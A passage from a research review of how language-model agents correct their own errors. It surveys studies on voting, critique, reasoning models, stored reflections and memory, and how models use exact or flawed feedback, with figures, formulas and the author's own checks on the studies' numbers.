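For Blocksworld, a plain vote would be a weak baseline because a problem can have many valid plans, which would split the votes. A better control would be to generate new plans, without showing the model its earlier failures, until the critic accepted one. If every problem were equally hard, three independent plans, each with a 49.8% chance of being right, would include a right one 87% of the time. Real problems differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower. Still, much of the gain might come from the critic selecting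 a good plan, and less from the planner learning from its criticism.

Voting and critique can also be combined. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, generated eight solutions to each mathematics problem, put each solution through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and then took a vote. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% with this method, against 29.4% with a plain vote over eight solutions. The larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 81.6%, against 79.0% with the plain vote.

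This comparison gives both methods the same number of solutions but not the same number of model calls. Each solution took one call to write and twelve more to refine, so the method made 104 calls and the plain vote made eight. Bilal and colleagues also ran the method without the critique, so that the model rewrote and corrected its solutions with no written list of faults. Qwen2.5-1.5B then scored 55.6%, keeping more than nine tenths of its gain over the plain vote. This suggests that most of the gain came from the extra passes over each solution.

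Majority voting has limits of its own, because it can't remove an error that most of the answers share. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, examined this in Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning. If a problem has n wrong answers, of which nₐ give the particular answer a, then the chance that two of them match is

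C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

When a model is wrong, it is more likely to repeat the same error with reasoning switched on, so a vote among its answers is less likely to correct it. On MATH-500, switching reasoning on raised the chance of repeating an error from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The chance rose in all ten comparisons, which covered five benchmarks and two model sizes.

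The overall loss was small, because the models also made fewer errors when they reasoned. On MATH-500, a vote over eight answers recovered about a quarter of the accuracy that a single answer lacked, whether or not the models reasoned. Althoubi also tested seven ways of giving more weight to answers in which the model seemed more confident. In 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, none was reliably better than counting every vote equally. Answers to which the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model assigned a higher probability were more likely to be correct when it didn't reason, but more likely to be wrong when it did. An agent that used this kind of confidence to decide when to revise could therefore revise correct answers and keep incorrect ones.

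### Models that revise before they answer

Reasoning models make it harder to ask the older question of whether a model can correct its first answer without outside evidence, because they have already done a good deal of revision before giving that answer. They have learned to write a long chain of reasoning in which they often reject a step and try another. This is also intrinsic self-correction, even though it happens within one answer.

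Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, offers an explanation of why other models so rarely do this. The test placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. When the user's message stated that 1 + 1 is 3, one model politely corrected it. When the statement stood in the model's own reply, the model left it there and ended its turn. The "blind spot" measures the difference:

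blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error from the user)

Across 14 models without reasoning training, it averaged 64.5%. This partly explains why a model makes errors it can recognise, since these models had the knowledge but did not apply it to their own output.

The blind spot seems to come from the models' training data. In the ordinary training sets that Tsui examined, the typical example contains no words that mark a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models contain many. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. When its reply began with an error, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time in its ordinary mode, 79.3% with "Wait" added, and 89.4% in its reasoning mode.

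But planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. When Tsui took mistakes that models had actually made and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. So the 2023 objection may still hold for most of the models' own errors, which the models may lack the knowledge to correct. The test also contains only wrong answers, so it can't show how often "Wait" would cause a model to abandon a right one.

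Reasoning models gain little from a further round of critique. Tie and colleagues found that most methods left DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model, close to its original score while taking more time. Stav and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 34.2% to 35.4%.

Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, measured repairs and damage during reasoning on problems from GSM8K and MATH-500. They stopped two small reasoning models after every 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and had them answer immediately. Then they let the models continue from the same point for another 256 tokens and answer again.

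| | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.6% | 1.4% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 18.9% | 1.9% | 91% |

These damage rates are far below GPT-4's rate of about 9% in 2023. Roughly 87% of Qwen3-8B's answers at the stopping points were already right, and 82% of the DeepSeek model's, so by the formula another 256 tokens would add about two percentage points to each. Some of the repairs are probably just completed calculations, since a model that has to answer halfway through one will often be wrong and then right once it finishes. The figures therefore overstate how often the models found and fixed a real mistake.

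Qwen3-8B failed to correct about two thirds of its wrong answers in any of four separate continuations. Ideally, a system that decides when to keep reasoning would distinguish these answers from those that more reasoning can correct. Chu and colleagues trained simple predictors to make this distinction, using signals such as how long the model had held its current answer. The predictors were fairly good at identifying answers that were likely to be wrong, but they added little information about whether further reasoning would correct them.

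## Lessons an agent stores from its failures

An agent that can't correct a mistake on the spot may still learn from it before the next attempt. To write a useful reflection, a Reflexion agent has to work out which of its steps caused the failure. Shinn and colleagues call this the credit-assignment problem, a term from reinforcement learning. A conventional reinforcement learner can compare thousands of attempts to see which actions tend to lead to success, but a Reflexion agent has only a handful, often with just a "pass" or "fail" for each.

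A "fail" result doesn't show which step was at fault, so the model has to guess the cause from its record of the attempt. The agent stores this guess as a reflection, which later returns in the context with nothing to mark it as less certain than an observation. In the desklamp run, for example, the reflection mixed an observed fact with a probably mistaken theory.

### Finding the decisive step

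In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents and labelled the step that decided each failure. Their best method found that step only 14.2% of the time.

Newer models do little better if they simply read the whole run and answer. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max could find the decisive step in 184 of these runs, defined as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. The models named that step in 15% to 18% of cases and came within one step of it in about 47%, which may still be close enough for a useful lesson.

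The models did much better when they first mapped which steps had used the results of which others, and then followed suspicious steps forwards and backwards, which raised exact accuracy to between 49% and 53%. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings, but a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing two rankings, so the final answer was five shared films instead of six. Following the links back from the answer leads to the comparison, where the mistake was, rather than to the search.

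In a second set of runs, where experimenters had planted the errors, a single reading was enough to find the decisive step about 70% of the time. Tests with planted errors therefore probably overstate how well agents diagnose their own failures.

Better diagnoses of failures also led to better lessons. When Deng and colleagues gave their diagnoses to a system that turns past runs into reusable instructions, accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points.

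### False lessons in the Reflexion logs

*Honest Lying* examines what happens when the guess is wrong. It re-analyses public logs of Reflexion on ALFWorld, which it attributes to GPT-3.5. In 50 of the 134 environments (one chore each), the agent failed at least once and wrote a reflection. The study measures repetition as

R = reflections that nearly copy an earlier one / all reflections after the first

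A near copy is at least 85% similar as a string of characters. The study calls the memory "frozen" if R is 0.5 or more, which was the case in 16 of the 50 environments. The agent took 7.6 trials on average in those 16 and 1.5 in the others. Part of this difference comes from the measure itself, since an agent that succeeds on its second trial has written only one reflection and has nothing to repeat.

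None of the 121 reflections in the frozen environments named the object the task was about. In one case, the task was to put a cooled mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The agent pursued the wrong task for 14 trials, although the environment displayed the correct one each time.

The study reran the 16 environments, wiping the memory before each trial, to test whether the memory was causing the failures. The agent solved two of them on the first trial, though in the original logs it had failed one seven times and the other eight times. It did not solve the other 14 in ten trials, and the study concludes that these were too hard for the model with or without memory.

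The study's own figures cast doubt on that conclusion. Its summary gives ordinary Reflexion a score of 0 out of 16, but it also lists how many trials each environment took, and 12 of the 16 numbers are below ten. The 16 numbers add up to 121, the number of reflections, so they must count failed trials. The failures presumably stopped because the agent succeeded. Exactly four environments had 12 or more failures, which fits Shinn and colleagues' finding that four chores remained unsolved after 12 trials.

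If so, the original agent solved 10 of the 14 "too hard" chores within ten trials, with its frozen memory in place. Either the reflections helped despite naming the wrong object, or the new runs differed from the old ones in more than memory. If the runs differed in other ways, the two quick successes are weaker evidence that memory did harm.

It would also be odd for an agent to complete so many chores while its notes were about other objects. The study took the correct object from the name of each game's folder, so if the numbering in the logs doesn't match the folders, it would have counted reflections about the right object as wrong. A fresh run of ordinary Reflexion with GPT-3.5 could test this possibility. The study reports such a run only for GPT-4o-mini, which named the right object in all 142 reflections and still solved only 2 of the 16.

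### Copying failure signals from the record

The study's remedy is to leave less of the diagnosis to the model. A short program searches the record for commands that returned "Nothing happens" and for commands the agent kept repeating. It copies them into the reflection prompt, along with the task. The model then explains those failures and writes a new plan.

With this change, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, and average repetition fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the agent solved only 3 of the 16 environments, one more than with no memory. The prompt restates the task and asks for exact object names, so a model can name the right object just by copying it from the prompt, and the 86% doesn't show that the diagnoses were correct. The program also finds only symptoms. It can report that a lamp did not turn on, but not that the agent was standing at the wrong desk.

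*Honest Lying* argues more generally that specific feedback prevents false lessons. It bases this on a comparison of four sets of Reflexion logs.

| Tasks | Feedback | Frozen memory |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Pass or fail | 55 of 67 (82%) |
| HotpotQA | Pass or fail | 46 of 100 (46%) |
| ALFWorld | Pass or fail | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| HumanEval | Unit tests | 4 of 23 (17%) |

HumanEval has the lowest rate, as the argument predicts, but the comparison can't show that feedback is the reason. WebShop and ALFWorld both give pass-or-fail feedback, yet their rates differ by 50 points. The rates for ALFWorld and HumanEval differ by 15 points, which could easily be chance with so few problems. The HotpotQA figure counts questions that the agent never answered correctly, so it doesn't measure repetition. The models may differ too. *Honest Lying* attributes all the logs to GPT-3.5, but Shinn and colleagues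 reported using GPT-3 for ALFWorld and GPT-4 for their main programming results.

A better test would keep the model and tasks the same and change only the feedback. The study comes close to this on the four frozen HumanEval problems, where a program copied the failed test and the type of error into the prompt. Average repetition fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two of the problems on its first attempt and wrote no reflections for them. On the other two, repetition rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and 1.00. The agent solved neither, although it had solved one of them in the original logs.

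Specific feedback can also mislead an agent, as the details of self-written tests misled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Correct specific feedback probably helps an agent learn the right lesson, but the Reflexion logs are weak evidence of this.

### Memory that outlives one task

A Reflexion agent discards its reflections when it moves to a new task. Many newer agents store past attempts or lessons in long-term memory and retrieve those from tasks similar to the current one. A false lesson can then affect tasks other than the one it came from.

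In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, including its errors. They compared four rules for storing attempts, using agents built on GPT-4o-mini. One agent queried medical records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right under each rule.

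| What the agent stores | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that an LLM approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that match the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The agents did worse when they stored every attempt than when they stored nothing new, and the difference was clear for two of the three. Filtering attempts with an LLM helped a great deal with medical records, but the driving agent still did worse than with its small original memory of correct examples. Filtering with oracle labels worked best for all three agents, but this only shows what a perfect filter could achieve.

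A simple model shows how errors can accumulate. Suppose that an agent retrieves one stored attempt for each task and stores the result. With a correct example, it goes wrong with probability e. A wrong example also spoils a share c of the attempts that would otherwise have been right. The share w of wrong entries then settles where

w = e + (1 − e)cw, or w = e / (1 − (1 − e)c)

With e = 0.1 and c = 0.5, about 18% of entries end up wrong. With c = 0.9, about 53% do, even though an agent with a perfect memory would make errors only 10% of the time.

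Deleting a false lesson may not remove its effects. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that the lesson may already have shaped the agent's actions, and that the model can derive it again from the record of those actions. Their direct evidence for this cycle is only a correlation. Lessons derived from runs that had used a harmful-looking lesson were more likely to look harmful themselves, but harder tasks may have produced both.

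Their stronger evidence is about whether to store lessons at all. One version of their agent wrote lessons from past runs when it needed them and then discarded them, while the other kept them for later tasks. Discarding the lessons gave better results in all four comparisons. With Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, the success rate was 54.7% when the agent discarded its lessons and 26.7% when it kept them. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the rates were 96.0% and 92.7%.

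A wrong lesson doesn't always do much damage. Wang and colleagues also gave Qwen3-Coder-Next ready-made instructions for 30 tasks in simulated phone and web apps. It solved 40% of the tasks with useful instructions, 23% with none and 20% with wrong ones, so it solved about one task fewer with wrong instructions than with none.

### When rewriting spoils good lessons

Lessons can become faulty even when the experience behind them was correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least once in ten runs without memory, with an average accuracy of 58.5%. The model then wrote lessons from correct solutions to the same puzzles and kept updating those lessons. Its accuracy fell to 55.1% after one pass and 38.5% after ten.

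In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed only how the model could update its memory.

| Permitted updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

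The model did best with the original solutions. Rewriting the lessons hurt its performance, and so did seeing earlier lessons while writing new ones, presumably because the model built on their mistakes. The model had already lost some information when it first turned a solution into a lesson.

More capable models have the same problem to a lesser degree. When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, its accuracy rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still better than without memory. A peak is the best of several measurements, so part of each later fall may be chance.

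### Checking a lesson before storing it

Few agents try to keep false lessons out of their memory. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that checking a memory entry after it is written and before it is used is "barely a stage at all" in current systems.

Such a check can make the same two kinds of error as a test, so some false lessons will still get through. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) calls the share of stored lessons that are false the contamination rate. If half of the proposed lessons are false, and the check accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the false ones, the rate is 25%. A stricter check would lower the rate further but would probably also reject more correct lessons. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) counts that as a drawback because later tasks lose useful information.

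Most of these checks rely on an LLM's judgement. In *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), two LLM reviewers must both accept a lesson and find support for it in the record. The verifier in *MemGuard* (2026) uses only information available to the agent, such as error messages and public test results, and can label an attempt "uncertain". In a WebShop test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 screened each new lesson, which raised success from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they gave the screened lessons to the agent that normally discards its lessons, its success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

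In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test each lesson by returning the model to the decision that the lesson came from and comparing the probabilities of its next actions with and without the lesson. They keep the lesson if it makes a good action more likely or a bad one less likely by a large enough margin. Most of the 2,785 proposed lessons barely changed the probabilities, and some made the model more likely to repeat the action that had failed. With this check, Qwen3.5-27B completed 96.3% of new ALFWorld chores, compared with 92.5% for the best competing method, and stored 41% fewer lessons than without the check.

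The check still depends on credit assignment by the model, which decides in hindsight which actions were good. It can therefore confirm that a lesson has its intended effect, but not that the diagnosis was right. On ALFWorld, it also compares only the first token of each action, usually the verb, so it could miss a lesson that makes the agent take a tomato instead of a mug.

An agent can also check a lesson just before using it. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, linked each lesson to the run it came from. According to one stored rule, a lamp task is over once the object is next to the lit lamp, but the run behind the rule contradicted this. An agent that followed the rule failed a task it could solve without memory.

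Across eight sets of tasks, the agent's average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with lessons alone and 90.2 with lessons and links. With the links, it failed 4.5% of the tasks it normally solved without memory, compared with 6.5% when it had only the lessons. Memory did not cause all of these failures, since the agent failed 9.7% of the same tasks when it retried them without memory.

On two of the benchmarks, Lee and colleagues also tested lessons from failed and successful runs separately. Lessons from failed runs alone gave better scores than lessons from successful runs alone, and using both was best. But lessons from failures were riskier. On Minecraft crafting tasks, an agent with only those lessons failed 9.3% of the tasks it normally solved, or 7.1% if it could look up the original runs.

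## Correct feedback that agents fail to use

A reliable loop needs correct feedback and a model that turns it into the right change. Suppose u is the share of feedback that is correct, and v is the share of correct feedback that leads to a successful correction. Ignoring cases where the model fixes an answer despite wrong feedback, a round of revision corrects a share uv of the wrong answers. If u and v are both 50%, the agent corrects a quarter of its mistakes, and perfect feedback would raise that only to half if v stayed the same.

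False tool outputs, faulty tests and mistaken self-critique all lower u. To measure v alone, experimenters have to supply feedback they know is correct.

### Hints from a model that knows the answer

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use near-ideal feedback. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with and without extended thinking), and they had up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback on what had gone wrong, using the correct answer, the earlier attempts and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. Software masked the final answer if the feedback gave it away.

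The researchers compared each solver's accuracy on nine tasks with a target, the accuracy of an ideal solver that used all the feedback. The solvers usually improved quickly over the first two to four attempts, then levelled off below the target. After ten attempts, the best were still 15% to 25% below it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap there is about five to seven problems.

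The GPQA gap is smaller but more surprising, because each question has only four options. A program that crossed off rejected options would score 100% by the fourth attempt. Llama 4 Maverick reached 96.5% with detailed feedback and 85.9% when told only that its answer was wrong. A model that is still wrong after ten attempts must have repeated an option it had already been told was wrong. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues saw the same repetition on other multiple-choice questions, where models often stayed with one or two options throughout. When the researchers had the solver write 25 answers per attempt and discarded those already rejected, accuracy rose but remained below the target.

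In one example, Llama 4 Scout was asked how likely a random point in a rectangle is to be closer to the centre than to any corner. It assumed that these points form a smaller rectangle with half the side lengths, and answered 1/4. The feedback correctly explained that the boundaries are slanted lines, each halfway between the centre and a corner. When asked whether it had changed its view, the model said yes and described the slanted lines, but then answered 1/4 again. The correct answer is 1/2, because each slanted line cuts a quarter of the rectangle into equal halves. Across all models and tasks, solvers said they understood the feedback more than 95% of the time, so an agent's claim to have understood a correction is poor evidence that it will apply it.

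Another of the paper's examples of resistance to feedback is less convincing. The question asks which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, and Llama 4 Scout chose wheat, citing Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. GPT-4.1 mini's feedback was to look for the crop that came first, without naming it, and Llama 4 Scout chose wheat again. Histories of that revolution usually start with Borlaug's work on wheat, so the reference answer is probably wrong and the model had good reason to keep its own.

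The feedback was therefore good but not perfect. For four of the tasks, another model, o4-mini, reviewed the questions that Claude 3.7 never solved and classified the cause of each failure. Depending on the task, it attributed 63% to 100% of the failures to resistance to feedback and up to 31% to faulty feedback. Its classifications matched those of human annotators on 96% of a sample, but a wrong label in the dataset could mislead both the model and the annotators.

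### Which answers resist correction

The results did not support several plausible explanations for why models fail to use correct feedback. Llama 3.3 was no more resistant to feedback about well-known subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views, than about obscure ones. Harder problems didn't make models more resistant either, since Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit. The models also often failed on different questions. All three Llama models failed on 36% of the AIME problems that at least one of them never solved, and this overlap was under 20% on most other tasks.

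Confidence is a harder case. An earlier abstract lists overconfidence among the causes ruled out, but the published abstract of *Feedback Friction* reports that high-confidence answers do resist correction. The measure of confidence behind this finding is semantic entropy. The experimenters sampled 50 answers to a question, grouped the ones that agreed, and computed

H = −Σᵢ Pᵢ log Pᵢ

where Pᵢ is the probability of answer i. If the model always gives the same answer, H is 0. At the lowest entropies, feedback corrected almost none of the errors, and at higher ones it corrected 40% to 80%.

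This may describe resistance more than it explains it. The solver wrote the 50 samples with the feedback already in its prompt, so low entropy can mean that it kept repeating its answer despite the feedback. Varied answers are also more likely to include a correct one by luck. If each of nine retries had an independent 10% chance of success, 61% of the errors would disappear without the model using the feedback.

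### Feedback that lists what is missing

In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave models more explicit feedback and saw much larger gains. They collected 1,000 problems, from bar exam essays to mathematics, and wrote a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items for each. An answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets every item. In "guided" revision, the model receives the items its answer failed. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed.

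| | First answer | Four revisions, no feedback | One guided revision | Four guided revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 81.7 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 76.4 | 94.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 57.6 | 91.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 64.8 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 43.2 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 30.1 |

Revision without feedback achieved little, as in most earlier tests of self-critique. With guidance, the order of the models changed. GPT-5 started well ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and finished behind both, so a good first answer doesn't imply good use of feedback. (A limit of 10,000 tokens may have held GPT-5 back.)

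The scores are probably higher than in *Feedback Friction* because the feedback contains more of the solution. Most of the checklists come from reference answers, and the grader checks the same items that the model receives as feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, GPT-4.1 mini had to give feedback without revealing the answer.

Two further tests varied how much of the feedback the models received. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received the whole checklist without being told which items it had failed, it reached 75.8%, 44.5 points higher than when it revised with no feedback. Telling it which items it had failed added another 18.9 points. For Llama 3.1 70B, the corresponding gains were 43.6 and 21.5 points. When Lee, Kim and colleagues disclosed only half of the items, models fixed the disclosed faults and mostly left the others. Entirely correct feedback can therefore still leave an agent with a wrong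 answer, because the agent treats the listed faults as the only ones.

### Feedback that is exact and complete

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, removed both the doubt about whether the feedback is right and the problem of unlisted faults. They used rules that a program can check, and the same program wrote the feedback and decided whether the draft passed. The rules came in three families, with 480 cases each:

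- Exact length: the text must have a given number of words and keep certain words or phrases. The program reports the current count, the target, how many words to add or delete, and anything missing.
- Lexical: given words must appear, sometimes in given positions or at the ends of sentences.
- Compositional: the text must have a given number of sentences, and either avoid certain words or keep each sentence within a length limit.

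Each of 19 models wrote a draft and could revise it up to eight times. These are some of the success rates, in per cent.

| | Exact length, first draft | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
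| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8 | 70.1 | 54.8 | 97.1 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

Since the feedback was always right and complete, differences in the final scores must come from the models. Some models may score higher because they start from better drafts. To test this, Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave different models the same first drafts on 240 exact-length cases. Llama 3.1 8B brought 85.4% of GLM-4 9B's drafts to the right length, while GLM-4 9B did so for 8.3%. Across six such comparisons, Llama led by 42 to 77 percentage points. It also did better with the other models' drafts than with its own.

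### Responding to a request for twenty more words

The exact-length task also shows how a model responds to a correction of a known size. Suppose a draft is d words too long, and the model always makes a fraction k of the requested change. After t revisions the error is

(1 − k)ᵗ × d

With k = 0.5, a draft that is 40 words too long is within one word of the target after six revisions. With k = 0 it never changes, and with k = 2 it alternates between 40 words too long and 40 too short.

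Real models adjust length less regularly. Jiang, Liu and colleagues kept the starting text the same and asked models to add or delete between 1 and 50 words. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90% of the time, but 21% of its edits left the text further from the target than before. Qwen3 8B changed it in the right direction 47% of the time and left the word count unchanged in half of its edits. The larger Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the length unchanged when asked for anything between deleting 10 words and adding 20.

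A model can respond well to a single request and still fail the task. Gemma 2 9B's typical edits were fairly close to the requested size, but it completed only 29.6% of the exact-length cases. A plausible reason is that these cases require an exact count, which a model can keep missing if its edits are usually a few words off.

In 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the family, the model also repeated an earlier draft character for character. About half of the failures on the first two families, and 71% on the third, ended with three identical drafts in a row. The locally run models always chose the most likely next token, which encourages repetition. But in a smaller test with three of them, choosing tokens partly at random did little to raise success.

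Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested whether models repeat themselves because their context contains their own failed drafts. Once a model had started to repeat itself, they deleted the earlier drafts and feedback, keeping only the task, the current draft and its report. On the exact-length test, this made the next draft more likely to be new, by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose much less, from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM. In some of the other tests, deleting the history made repetition more likely. Allowing more revisions didn't help much either. Of 144 failed runs that continued to 32 revisions or until the context was full, 12 succeeded, ten of them Llama's.

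### What the near-perfect scores show

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had little of this trouble. On exact length, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 5.2% for first drafts to 32.4%, 63.0%, 84.3% and 96.0% after one, two, three and four revisions. Each revision fixed a larger share of the drafts that were still wrong: 29%, 45%, 58% and then 75%. Retries usually get less reliable as the easy tasks drop out, but here each revision presumably left a smaller error to correct.

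The limit has therefore largely disappeared for the strongest models when the rules are simple and a program lists every violation. This helps agents that have to match a format or satisfy a style checker. It also makes results from Claude 3.7 or an 8-billion-parameter model a poor guide to how current models use such feedback.

This result doesn't show how well models use feedback on harder work. The exact-length texts had targets of 10 to 500 words, and the feedback gave both the error and the fix. A model told to "delete seven words" knows what to do, whereas one told that "the boundary is a slanted line" still has most of the problem to solve. Nothing else changed between drafts, and nobody measured the quality of the finished texts. Jiang, Liu and colleagues exclude subjective goals, incomplete feedback and changing environments from their conclusions.

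*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on harder tasks. It compares five independent attempts with five successive attempts that include feedback after each failure. On 28 tasks that require reasoning in specialised domains, no model solved more than about 14% with independent attempts. With feedback, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 50%. An LLM wrote the critiques for these tasks, so flawed critiques may explain some of the remaining failures.

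Programming gives a cleaner comparison because the feedback consisted of details of the failed tests. On 40 problems from HumanEval Pro, the best and worst of four models were 10.8 points apart with independent tries and 51.7 points apart with feedback. Choosing a model by its independent tries on ten problems gave one that solved an average of 70.8% of new problems with feedback. Choosing by three attempts with feedback raised this to 96.8%. On a set of complex instructions, feedback instead narrowed the gap from 33.3 points to 6.7. The sets have only 30 to 45 tasks each, but the nearly fivefold increase in the programming gap is hard to explain by chance.

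Yen and colleagues also found revisions that fixed everything in the feedback and still failed, because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met. This risk grows with the number of requirements. Suppose a model always fixes the fault it is told about, but has a 1% chance of breaking each of the other requirements. The revision succeeds 91% of the time with 9 other requirements, but only 37% of the time with 99. A model could therefore revise short texts with a few rules almost perfectly and still struggle to change a large program without breaking something.

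Agents on long tasks often have to summarise their previous attempts, but doing so sometimes lowered success in Yen and colleagues' tests. Deleting the history entirely had mixed effects in the exact-feedback experiments, so there is probably no single best way to handle it.

### Why more trust is not the remedy

The same model can ignore true feedback and repeat false tool outputs, even though the first seems to call for more trust in feedback and the second for less. DeepSeek V4 Flash still broke a rule in 45% of the lexical cases after up to eight correct and complete reports. It also adopted almost half of the plausible errors from Yang and colleagues' falsified code executor.

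Part of the explanation is that a model can adopt a false number just by copying it into its answer, whereas using a true criticism requires finding a new solution. The model may fail to find one even if it fully accepts the criticism. Llama 4 Scout acknowledged that the boundaries were slanted but then solved the problem the old way, so more trust in the feedback would not have helped.

A model's confidence can also lead it to reject correct feedback. If confidence and resistance to feedback are in fact linked, a model resists most where it is sure, including on questions where it is sure of a wrong answer. It accepts false outputs most easily where it knows too little to recognise them, as with the false summaries of recent papers in Yang and colleagues' tests.

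A general change in trust makes a model more likely, or less likely, to act on true and false feedback alike. Suppose a model acts on 70% of true feedback and 50% of false feedback. An instruction to trust its sources might raise these rates to 85% and 70%, and a warning might lower them to 50% and 30%. If one piece of feedback in ten is false, the model responds wrongly to 32% of all feedback at first, 20.5% with the instruction and 48% with the warning. The instruction produces the fewest errors, but it makes the model act on more false feedback, which matters if those errors are more harmful.

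To reduce both errors, the model has to get better at telling true feedback from false and at applying the corrections it accepts. Training could reward the first skill by mixing true and false corrections, as Dong and colleagues did on a small scale, so that the model isn't rewarded for always agreeing or always doubting. The second skill needs practice on true corrections that are hard to apply.
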